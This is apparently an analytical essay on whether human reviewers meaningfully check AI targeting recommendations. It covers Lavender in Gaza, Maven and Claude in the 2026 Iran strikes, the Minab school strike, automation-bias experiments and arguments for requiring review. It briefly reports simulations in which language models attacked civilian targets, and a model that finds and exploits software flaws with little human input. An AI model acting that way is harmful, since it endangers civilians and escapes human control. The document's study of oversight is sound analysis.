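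One person working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks (206 hours) at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, the review would take almost 18 years.

Officers spent the 20 seconds only on checking who the target was. A separate tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a marked man entered his home. They also had to choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it would kill, so a strike took more than 20 seconds of human work. But nothing in Abraham's account suggests that anyone checked again at these later steps whether the man was a militant.

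About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's list by hand. They found that the program had identified links to Hamas correctly in about 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved its wider use. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 percent. At 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. This is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. The list's length and error rate also depended on the cutoff score officers chose.

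Checking a random sample is a sensible way to measure a program's accuracy, but it doesn't correct errors among the people outside the sample. If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew that about one in ten people on the list was there by mistake and still dropped the checks that might have identified them.

Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarized the military's position as being that the data are only advisory and humans make the key decisions. The accounts differ partly because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did, but the two sides also contradict each other on whether the rules required a look at the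 underlying intelligence. Logs of which files the analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of this, but the military does not appear to have released any.

Later reporting has added context but apparently no second measurement of Lavender's accuracy. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that Israel had loosened its rules on the first day of the war, letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces still followed the law.

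In August 2025 The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the database would have missed any fighters who had not been identified by name. The 17 percent does not measure how often Lavender identified fighters correctly, because a bomb can kill a correctly identified fighter along with his whole family.

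### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, as the Arms Control Association reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day.

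These totals are official, but nobody has published how many of the targets AI proposed. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which draws on more than a dozen unnamed people, reports that Maven suggests targets, supplies precise coordinates and ranks the targets by importance, and that AI tools also evaluate strikes afterward.

Accounts differ on what Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven, contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven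 to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The first two accounts are compatible, because a model that searches thousands of documents and directs an analyst to one building can strongly influence what the military strikes, even if the analyst creates the target herself. The claim that AI found all 1,000 targets is less plausible, because the United States had been compiling target lists for a war with Iran for decades. On the first day, Maven probably ranked and processed many targets that people had found years earlier. This is an inference, and the share of targets found earlier could be anywhere from a few percent to most of them.

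A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves targets after the legal review. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Both accounts describe the normal process but don't show how closely anyone followed it in February.

### How much time reviewers could have had

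The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets, but a simple formula gives the time that any assumed staff would have had:

review time per target = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ targets

Suppose there were 20 reviewers, a number borrowed from the XVIII Airborne Corps exercise in which 20 people using Maven did the work of 2,000. Central Command may have had far more. The New York Times reported that two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like this one.

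| Hypothetical staff | Period | Person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20, all on duty throughout | 24 hours | 28.8 |
| 20, half on duty at a time | 24 hours | 14.4 |
| 200, half on duty at a time | 24 hours | 144 |
| 20, each working 8 hours a day | 30 days | 288 |

These figures are totals for everyone who works on a target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer must each study it, 14.4 person-minutes leaves less than five minutes for each. That might be enough for an isolated radar station, but probably not for a building in a town.

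The formula gives the most time reviewers could have spent, and they may have spent much less, so a large staff does not prove that review was careful. At the 20 seconds per target described in Gaza, one person could approve 180 targets an hour and all 1,000 in under six hours.

The calculation does not work for targets that people vetted before the war, because it divides one day's work by one day's strikes, and people may have done the work on those targets weeks or years earlier. With a month to prepare, the same 20 people would have almost five hours for each target (last row of the table). The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. That may not be much time per target, since 5,000 hours spread over 5,000 targets would be one hour each.

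Those early reviews may also have been out of date by February. Three people familiar with US vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again before the attack. A better calculation would count only the time people spent on a target after its last important change, but outsiders don't have the data for it.

The formula works better for targets that staff found during the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Any targets his staff found after that would not have had years of vetting.

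### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. O'Connor puts the civilian death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Public evidence shows some of what happened. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school. The US Navy has Tomahawks, but neither Israel nor Iran does. The base belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the school building was once part of it, but satellite images show that a barrier had separated the two by 2016. The images also show new public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had a website too, as The Business Standard reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid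 website and yearslong online presence*.

The explanations for the mistake come almost entirely from unnamed officials. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. They said officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labeled the school a military target. Officials considered new technology an unlikely cause.

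An analyst had apparently recorded the change in 2019. According to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the note never reached commanders because the analyst entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Twenty-five senators listed these failures, with the caution "if accurate", in a letter of July 13 and demanded the full investigation (U.S. Senate, 2026).

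Commanders may also have had a more direct warning. In July, Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported that the warnings were embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform and that analysts could not update everything before the attack.

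If these accounts are right, the mistake was almost the opposite of automation bias, because people dismissed a doubt that software had raised. In September, however, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan (2026) summarized the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates the findings.

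Both accounts could be true. Staff may have ignored warnings that a file was old because they expected software to warn them if the latest image showed a playground. This is a guess, but the Pentagon's report should be able to confirm it or rule it out.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. This suggests that software could have performed the check, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version failed at anything it was supposed to do.

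According to the same investigation, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm, whose main job was to look for such mistakes, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional under US doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered the vetting.

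Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal judgment about the whole operation. Whether the strike had direct human review is a narrower question that depends on what the people with the power to remove the target examined. A recent satellite image could have shown them that the building was a school, which the database's label could not. If one of them studied such an image and overlooked the sports field, the strike had direct review and the review failed. If they relied on the label and dismissed the warning about its age, their approval was nominal. Most of the reporting suggests that their approval was nominal.

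The Pentagon could probably say which it was. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Cohen, but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

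### Whether human judgment remained central

In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, writes that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders make the final decision. On this view, software is used to sort and rank information, not to make decisions. He thinks flawed intelligence was a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI.

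Albergotti also blames the people who build target lists from satellite photos and intelligence. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. A Lawfare article blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not that process included AI.

A similar error occurred without AI in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike they ordered killed three Chinese citizens.

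These arguments are strong evidence that people kept the authority to refuse and that AI was not necessary for the mistake, but much weaker evidence that anyone examined the targets. Fecteau mostly describes what doctrine requires. He also writes that operators validated the Minab strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, which might count as direct review, but he cites no record of it.

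The main argument against human judgment having been central is that operators had too little time to exercise it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. Kane and Chaudhry add that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. Fecteau, who shares part of this worry, warns that reviewers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

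However, nobody has published measured review times for Iran. Striking 1,000 targets in a day makes hurried review plausible, especially for targets that staff added shortly before the attack, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target that had been on a list for years. Even if reviewers had only minutes, that wouldn't show how many errors they would miss. Laboratory experiments offer better evidence on error rates than either war.

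At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, on September 16, 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Feldstein and four other witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so no witness could account for how Central Command had reviewed its targets.

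Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the debate over who decides overlooks the biggest risk. He told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such a check can reveal that a database is wrong before commanders use it for many more targets, though it could not have saved the children in Minab.

The military normally does such checks in three stages. Cohen's sources said the first two, completed within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this third stage. But according to his sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators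 had learned from their interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

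## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

In an experiment, unlike in Gaza or Iran, the researcher knows which of the machine's answers are wrong and can count how many of the wrong ones people accept. The results vary widely. In one pair of experiments, people usually deferred to a machine that disagreed with them, even though it answered at random. In another, wrong labels on a video made no detectable difference, probably because people could see what the video showed.

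### Volunteers judging targets and aircraft

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight gray images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random.

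The 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot gave a different one. The 423 people in the second experiment, which was online, did so 67.3 percent of the time. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's manner made little difference, and people still reversed their answer 65.1 percent of the time when a machine only displayed its verdict in a text box. People's initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had started out about 66 percent confident, and those who switched about 49 percent.

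These figures probably overstate how often a reviewer with real evidence would give in. The symbol had disappeared, so participants had only their memory of a brief glimpse. They also mistakenly rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which made deferring to it sensible, and they never found out whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

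Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong and was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. Overall, they changed 23 percent of their answers.

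The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. But these figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure willingness to rely on AI more than mistaken reliance. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice.

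### Cadets and serving personnel

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. These estimates adjust for practice scores and background in AI. The paper's simpler figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

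The cadets also switched more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 percent), while the description made little difference to the civilians. West Point's training may explain this, but the academy also selects its students, and the cadets answered three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

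Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong. Wrong labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. The cadets seem to have trusted their own eyes, and a rifle looks different from a camera. With 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

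In a much larger experiment for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system. They tested it on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. He reports no evidence of automation bias.

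That result is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically trust a machine over a person, but weaker evidence on how many errors they would catch. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as a study of whether decision-makers defer more to AI or to human analysts. An officer could trust software less than analysts and still approve most of the bad targets that either recommended.

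Research on senior officers has mostly measured their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. He did not test whether they could spot a bad recommendation.

### Doctors and language models

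Medicine has better data on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
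|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap probably exists because correct suggestions helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy well below what people achieved with no advice. The radiologists had the evidence and the authority to disagree, so their reviews could have met all the conditions for direct review and still missed most of the errors.

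Language models add a further problem because they can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. Whether fluency itself makes people more deferential is still largely untested. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians' diagnostic reasoning showed significant automation bias when a current language model gave them wrong advice. Military experiments have mostly used labels and short verdicts, so predicting how officers would handle a language model's page of argument about a building means extrapolating from clinical studies.

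### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Most of these experiments measure only commission, and Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect omissions. Omissions may matter just as much in targeting, for instance if staff relied on Maven to flag the stale intelligence about the school in Minab.

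A second mechanism is loss of vigilance, which worsens as the machine becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This may be partly because people are bad at finding rare things. In a simulated baggage screening task in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, and 30 percent of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong, so neither experiment tested how people review a system that rarely fails.

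People under time pressure have less evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers 3 or 4 percentage points more often. Those rounds gave people less time and also hid more parts of the aircraft, so we can't separate the two effects. They may work in much the same way, since reviewers also tend to defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

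Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. A reviewer who reads "arms depot" before opening the video may look for crates rather than children. Software can also anchor a commander by selecting what appears on the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander might check that building carefully and never consider the others. The aircraft task could not reveal this kind of error because every participant judged the same picture as the machine.

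Social pressure against refusing is the least studied of these mechanisms. An officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain herself to a superior, and if the target was real, she is responsible for the lost opportunity. If she approves and the strike goes wrong, she can put some of the blame on the software, which Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering. Lushenko adds that leaders set the culture in which subordinates decide whether to use AI, so an officer may go along with a system because everyone around her does.

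People also give way to advice from a familiar partner, human or machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets (48 percent) changed their answer. When it then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes were not errors, but it is uncomfortable that 28 future officers changed their answers twice when the facts had not changed.

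### Rejecting correct advice

People also make mistakes when they ignore a machine that is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's inquiry supports only a narrower claim, that the crew misreported what the ship's data showed.

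The pattern appears in ordinary professional work too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model apparently didn't use most of its help. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judging security recommendations tended to disagree more when told an AI had written them.

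Kahn and colleagues report a much larger effect. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. I would not put much weight on this, given the number of trials.

The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials with advice. The paper's figures cover 516 trials, so they seem to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

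In some tasks, people get better results by leaving the machine alone. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can be confident of this because it has observed a great many launches and can see immediately whether one has failed. By contrast, a targeting officer may never learn whether the man in a targeted house was a militant.

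### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the fraction of machine recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

*e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct ones that she rejects. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, so *e* is 5 percent.

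| Hypothetical reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Errors approved | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 5% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ignores the machine and is right 80% of the time | 23% | 40 | 10 | 190 |

The first three reviewers have the same override rate, but the third is useless. Of the 950 recommendations she approves, 5 percent are wrong, the same as with no review. An override rate near zero is more informative if we know that the system makes many mistakes, because then the reviewer must be missing them. In war, though, the system's error rate is usually unknown.

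The last reviewer catches 40 errors but also refuses 190 correct recommendations, so more than four fifths of her refusals are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision. It might be reasonable to hold back 190 legitimate strikes on buildings to avoid 40 wrong ones, especially if analysts can look again the next day. But a ship's captain who held fire against 190 real missiles would lose the ship.

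Working out *c* and *f* requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. *The extended hollowed mind* therefore proposes measuring how often people correct errors that researchers have planted and how long they spend checking.

### What helps, and how long it takes

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer prevents anchoring on it, but they can still change their minds afterward. Holbrook's participants all answered first, and most still deferred to the machine. Recording the first answer at least shows when a reviewer has switched. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing "cognitive forcing", which means making people deliberate before the advice appears or showing it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found that such methods reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals, a task with lower stakes than military decisions. Two extra minutes of deliberation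 on each of 1,000 targets would take just over 33 hours of reviewers' time.

Training probably helps reviewers catch errors, though the evidence is indirect. Besides the West Point comparison, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in AI literacy. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be careful with short courses, since people with a little background relied on AI most. Training takes time before a war, when time is easier to spare than during a review.

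Displaying uncertainty can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. The cadets responded to a simple statement about how well engineers had tested the adviser, but the comparable civilians did not. Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human sources and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations deserve as much trust as the analysts'. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

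None of these experiments tested the obvious remedy of adding a second reviewer. If two people each catch half the errors and work independently, together they miss a quarter. If the second sees the first one's signature and just agrees, they still miss half, with twice the labor. A second reviewer who starts from the video without seeing the machine's conclusion or her colleague's would be more useful, but she would need about as long as the first.

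### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Trained staff should do better than the volunteers because they know what a radar site looks like, can ask for another image, and know that a mistake could kill someone. Effects found in the laboratory can also be weaker in the field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not.

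Other differences make errors harder to catch in war than in these experiments. Real systems may be wrong much less often than the ones tested, which makes each error easier to miss. Reviewers work long shifts under commanders who want targets, while the West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a small amount of course credit. Expertise only partly protects against these errors, since even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

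The 8 percent from West Point and the 67 percent from Holbrook's second experiment are poor guides to the error rate in any particular headquarters. They come from different tasks and use different denominators, since Holbrook counted only rounds in which the machine disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. Nobody appears to have published how often officers who approve strikes catch errors made by the software they use in war.

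## Arguments for and against requiring human review of each decision

Some people think killing without human review is wrong in itself, so they would require review of every attack even if reviewers caught few errors. Others would drop the requirement even if reviewers caught most errors, because an enemy could act during the review.

The demand for control over each attack dates from 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Direct review of every decision is one strict way to meet that demand. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making the idea central to the debate. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that the phrase still has no agreed definition and is not part of humanitarian law. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace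 the "loop" terms with the phrase.

### Responsibility for a killing

1. Someone must be able to answer for every killing in war.
2. Only a person who reviewed the decision to kill can answer for it.
3. So a person must review every decision to kill.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that we owe even our enemies someone who accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that was and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute a war crime if there is nobody to charge. Sparrow accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, which makes the requirement that someone be responsible hard to reject.

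Premise 2 is weaker. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argued that we could not justly blame its programmers, the officer who sent it, or the machine. But he was describing a machine with something like its own beliefs and values, and he thought ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raised no new ethical questions. The Harpy is much closer to a fire-and-forget missile than to Sparrow's aircraft. The officer who launches it chooses the area, the hour and the kind of signal it targets, and she can be held responsible for choosing them badly.

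Armies hold commanders responsible for weapons they release, including artillery shells that land out of sight. Michael Santoro, a professor of management who writes about AI governance, would extend this responsibility to the people who design, buy and deploy AI systems. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he points out that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

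The law has a gap, however. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with automated cyberattacks, concludes that a state remains responsible for attacks its officials authorize, but that the rules on command responsibility make it harder to hold individuals accountable. Under those rules, a commander is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he fails to prevent or punish them. A machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which he could be liable. He would still be guilty of a crime of his own if he knowingly sent it against civilians, so the gap mostly concerns careless commanders.

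Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do. The relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, but they would still get no reasons, and agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) instead treats responsibility as collective. It would still prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop.

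Requiring a signature for each attack doesn't ensure that anyone can explain it. An officer who approves a strike on a building within seconds can be held responsible for not checking, but she can't say why the building was a target. An officer who reviews the decision directly can give the reasons for a particular death. The argument for requiring such review succeeds if relatives are entitled to those reasons, but advance approval is enough if a named commander only has to explain the limits she set.

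### Legal judgment in the particular case

1. The law requires every attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain.
2. Only a person can make these judgments, and only by considering the particular case.
3. So a person must judge every attack.

Premise 1 is standard law, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. But Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that the legal term "attack" can mean a larger concerted effort rather than a single explosion. One judgment might therefore cover many strikes.

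Premise 2 is most plausible in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behavior and context, but he argues that computers only compare pixels with statistical patterns. His own experience complicates this view. In August 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong, and the mistake left two Rangers wounded. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports.

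He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. But the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and in 2003 Patriots hit two aircraft, so mistakes also happen in the air.

AI models now do more than match patterns. They can read a legal rule and a description of a case, argue both sides and explain their answer, and they can carry out long technical tasks. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little or no human input.

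Older tests are therefore a poor guide to what current systems would do. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 0.90 times. Nobody appears to have published the same test with the models of late 2026. The nearly fourfold difference between LLaMA and Gemini may remain relevant longer than the individual rates, because it suggests that an army's choice of model can matter a great deal.

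Even an excellent model can't tell whether a child is planting a bomb if the camera shows only her back. A soldier nearby could shout to her or wait until she stands up. That advantage comes from being there, so an officer reviewing the same video at a headquarters doesn't have it.

Testers can count errors in target identification, so we could find out whether machines do it better than people, and for some targets they probably already do. Proportionality is harder to test because the law doesn't set how many civilian lives a given military gain is worth. A government could set a limit in advance, but a fixed limit, such as the 20 civilian deaths per strike that Israel reportedly allowed, doesn't vary with the importance of the target. A model could also take that importance into account. The better objection to letting a model make these choices is that it lacks the authority, because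 a democracy gives them to officers who answer to an elected government, however well a model reasons.

### Speed

1. An enemy that doesn't review its decisions will act sooner.
2. The side that acts sooner wins.
3. So an army that requires review will lose.

Premise 1 is usually true, but premise 2 depends on the kind of decision. The times below are rough.

| Decision | Time usually available | Likely cost of requiring direct review |
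|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | Seconds to a few minutes | The missile may hit |
| Fixing a known software flaw | Hours, and falling | Attackers may get in first |
| Striking a target that moves | Minutes to hours | Some targets escape |
| Striking a planned target | Days | More staff and a short delay |
| Opening or widening a war | Hours to months | Usually little |

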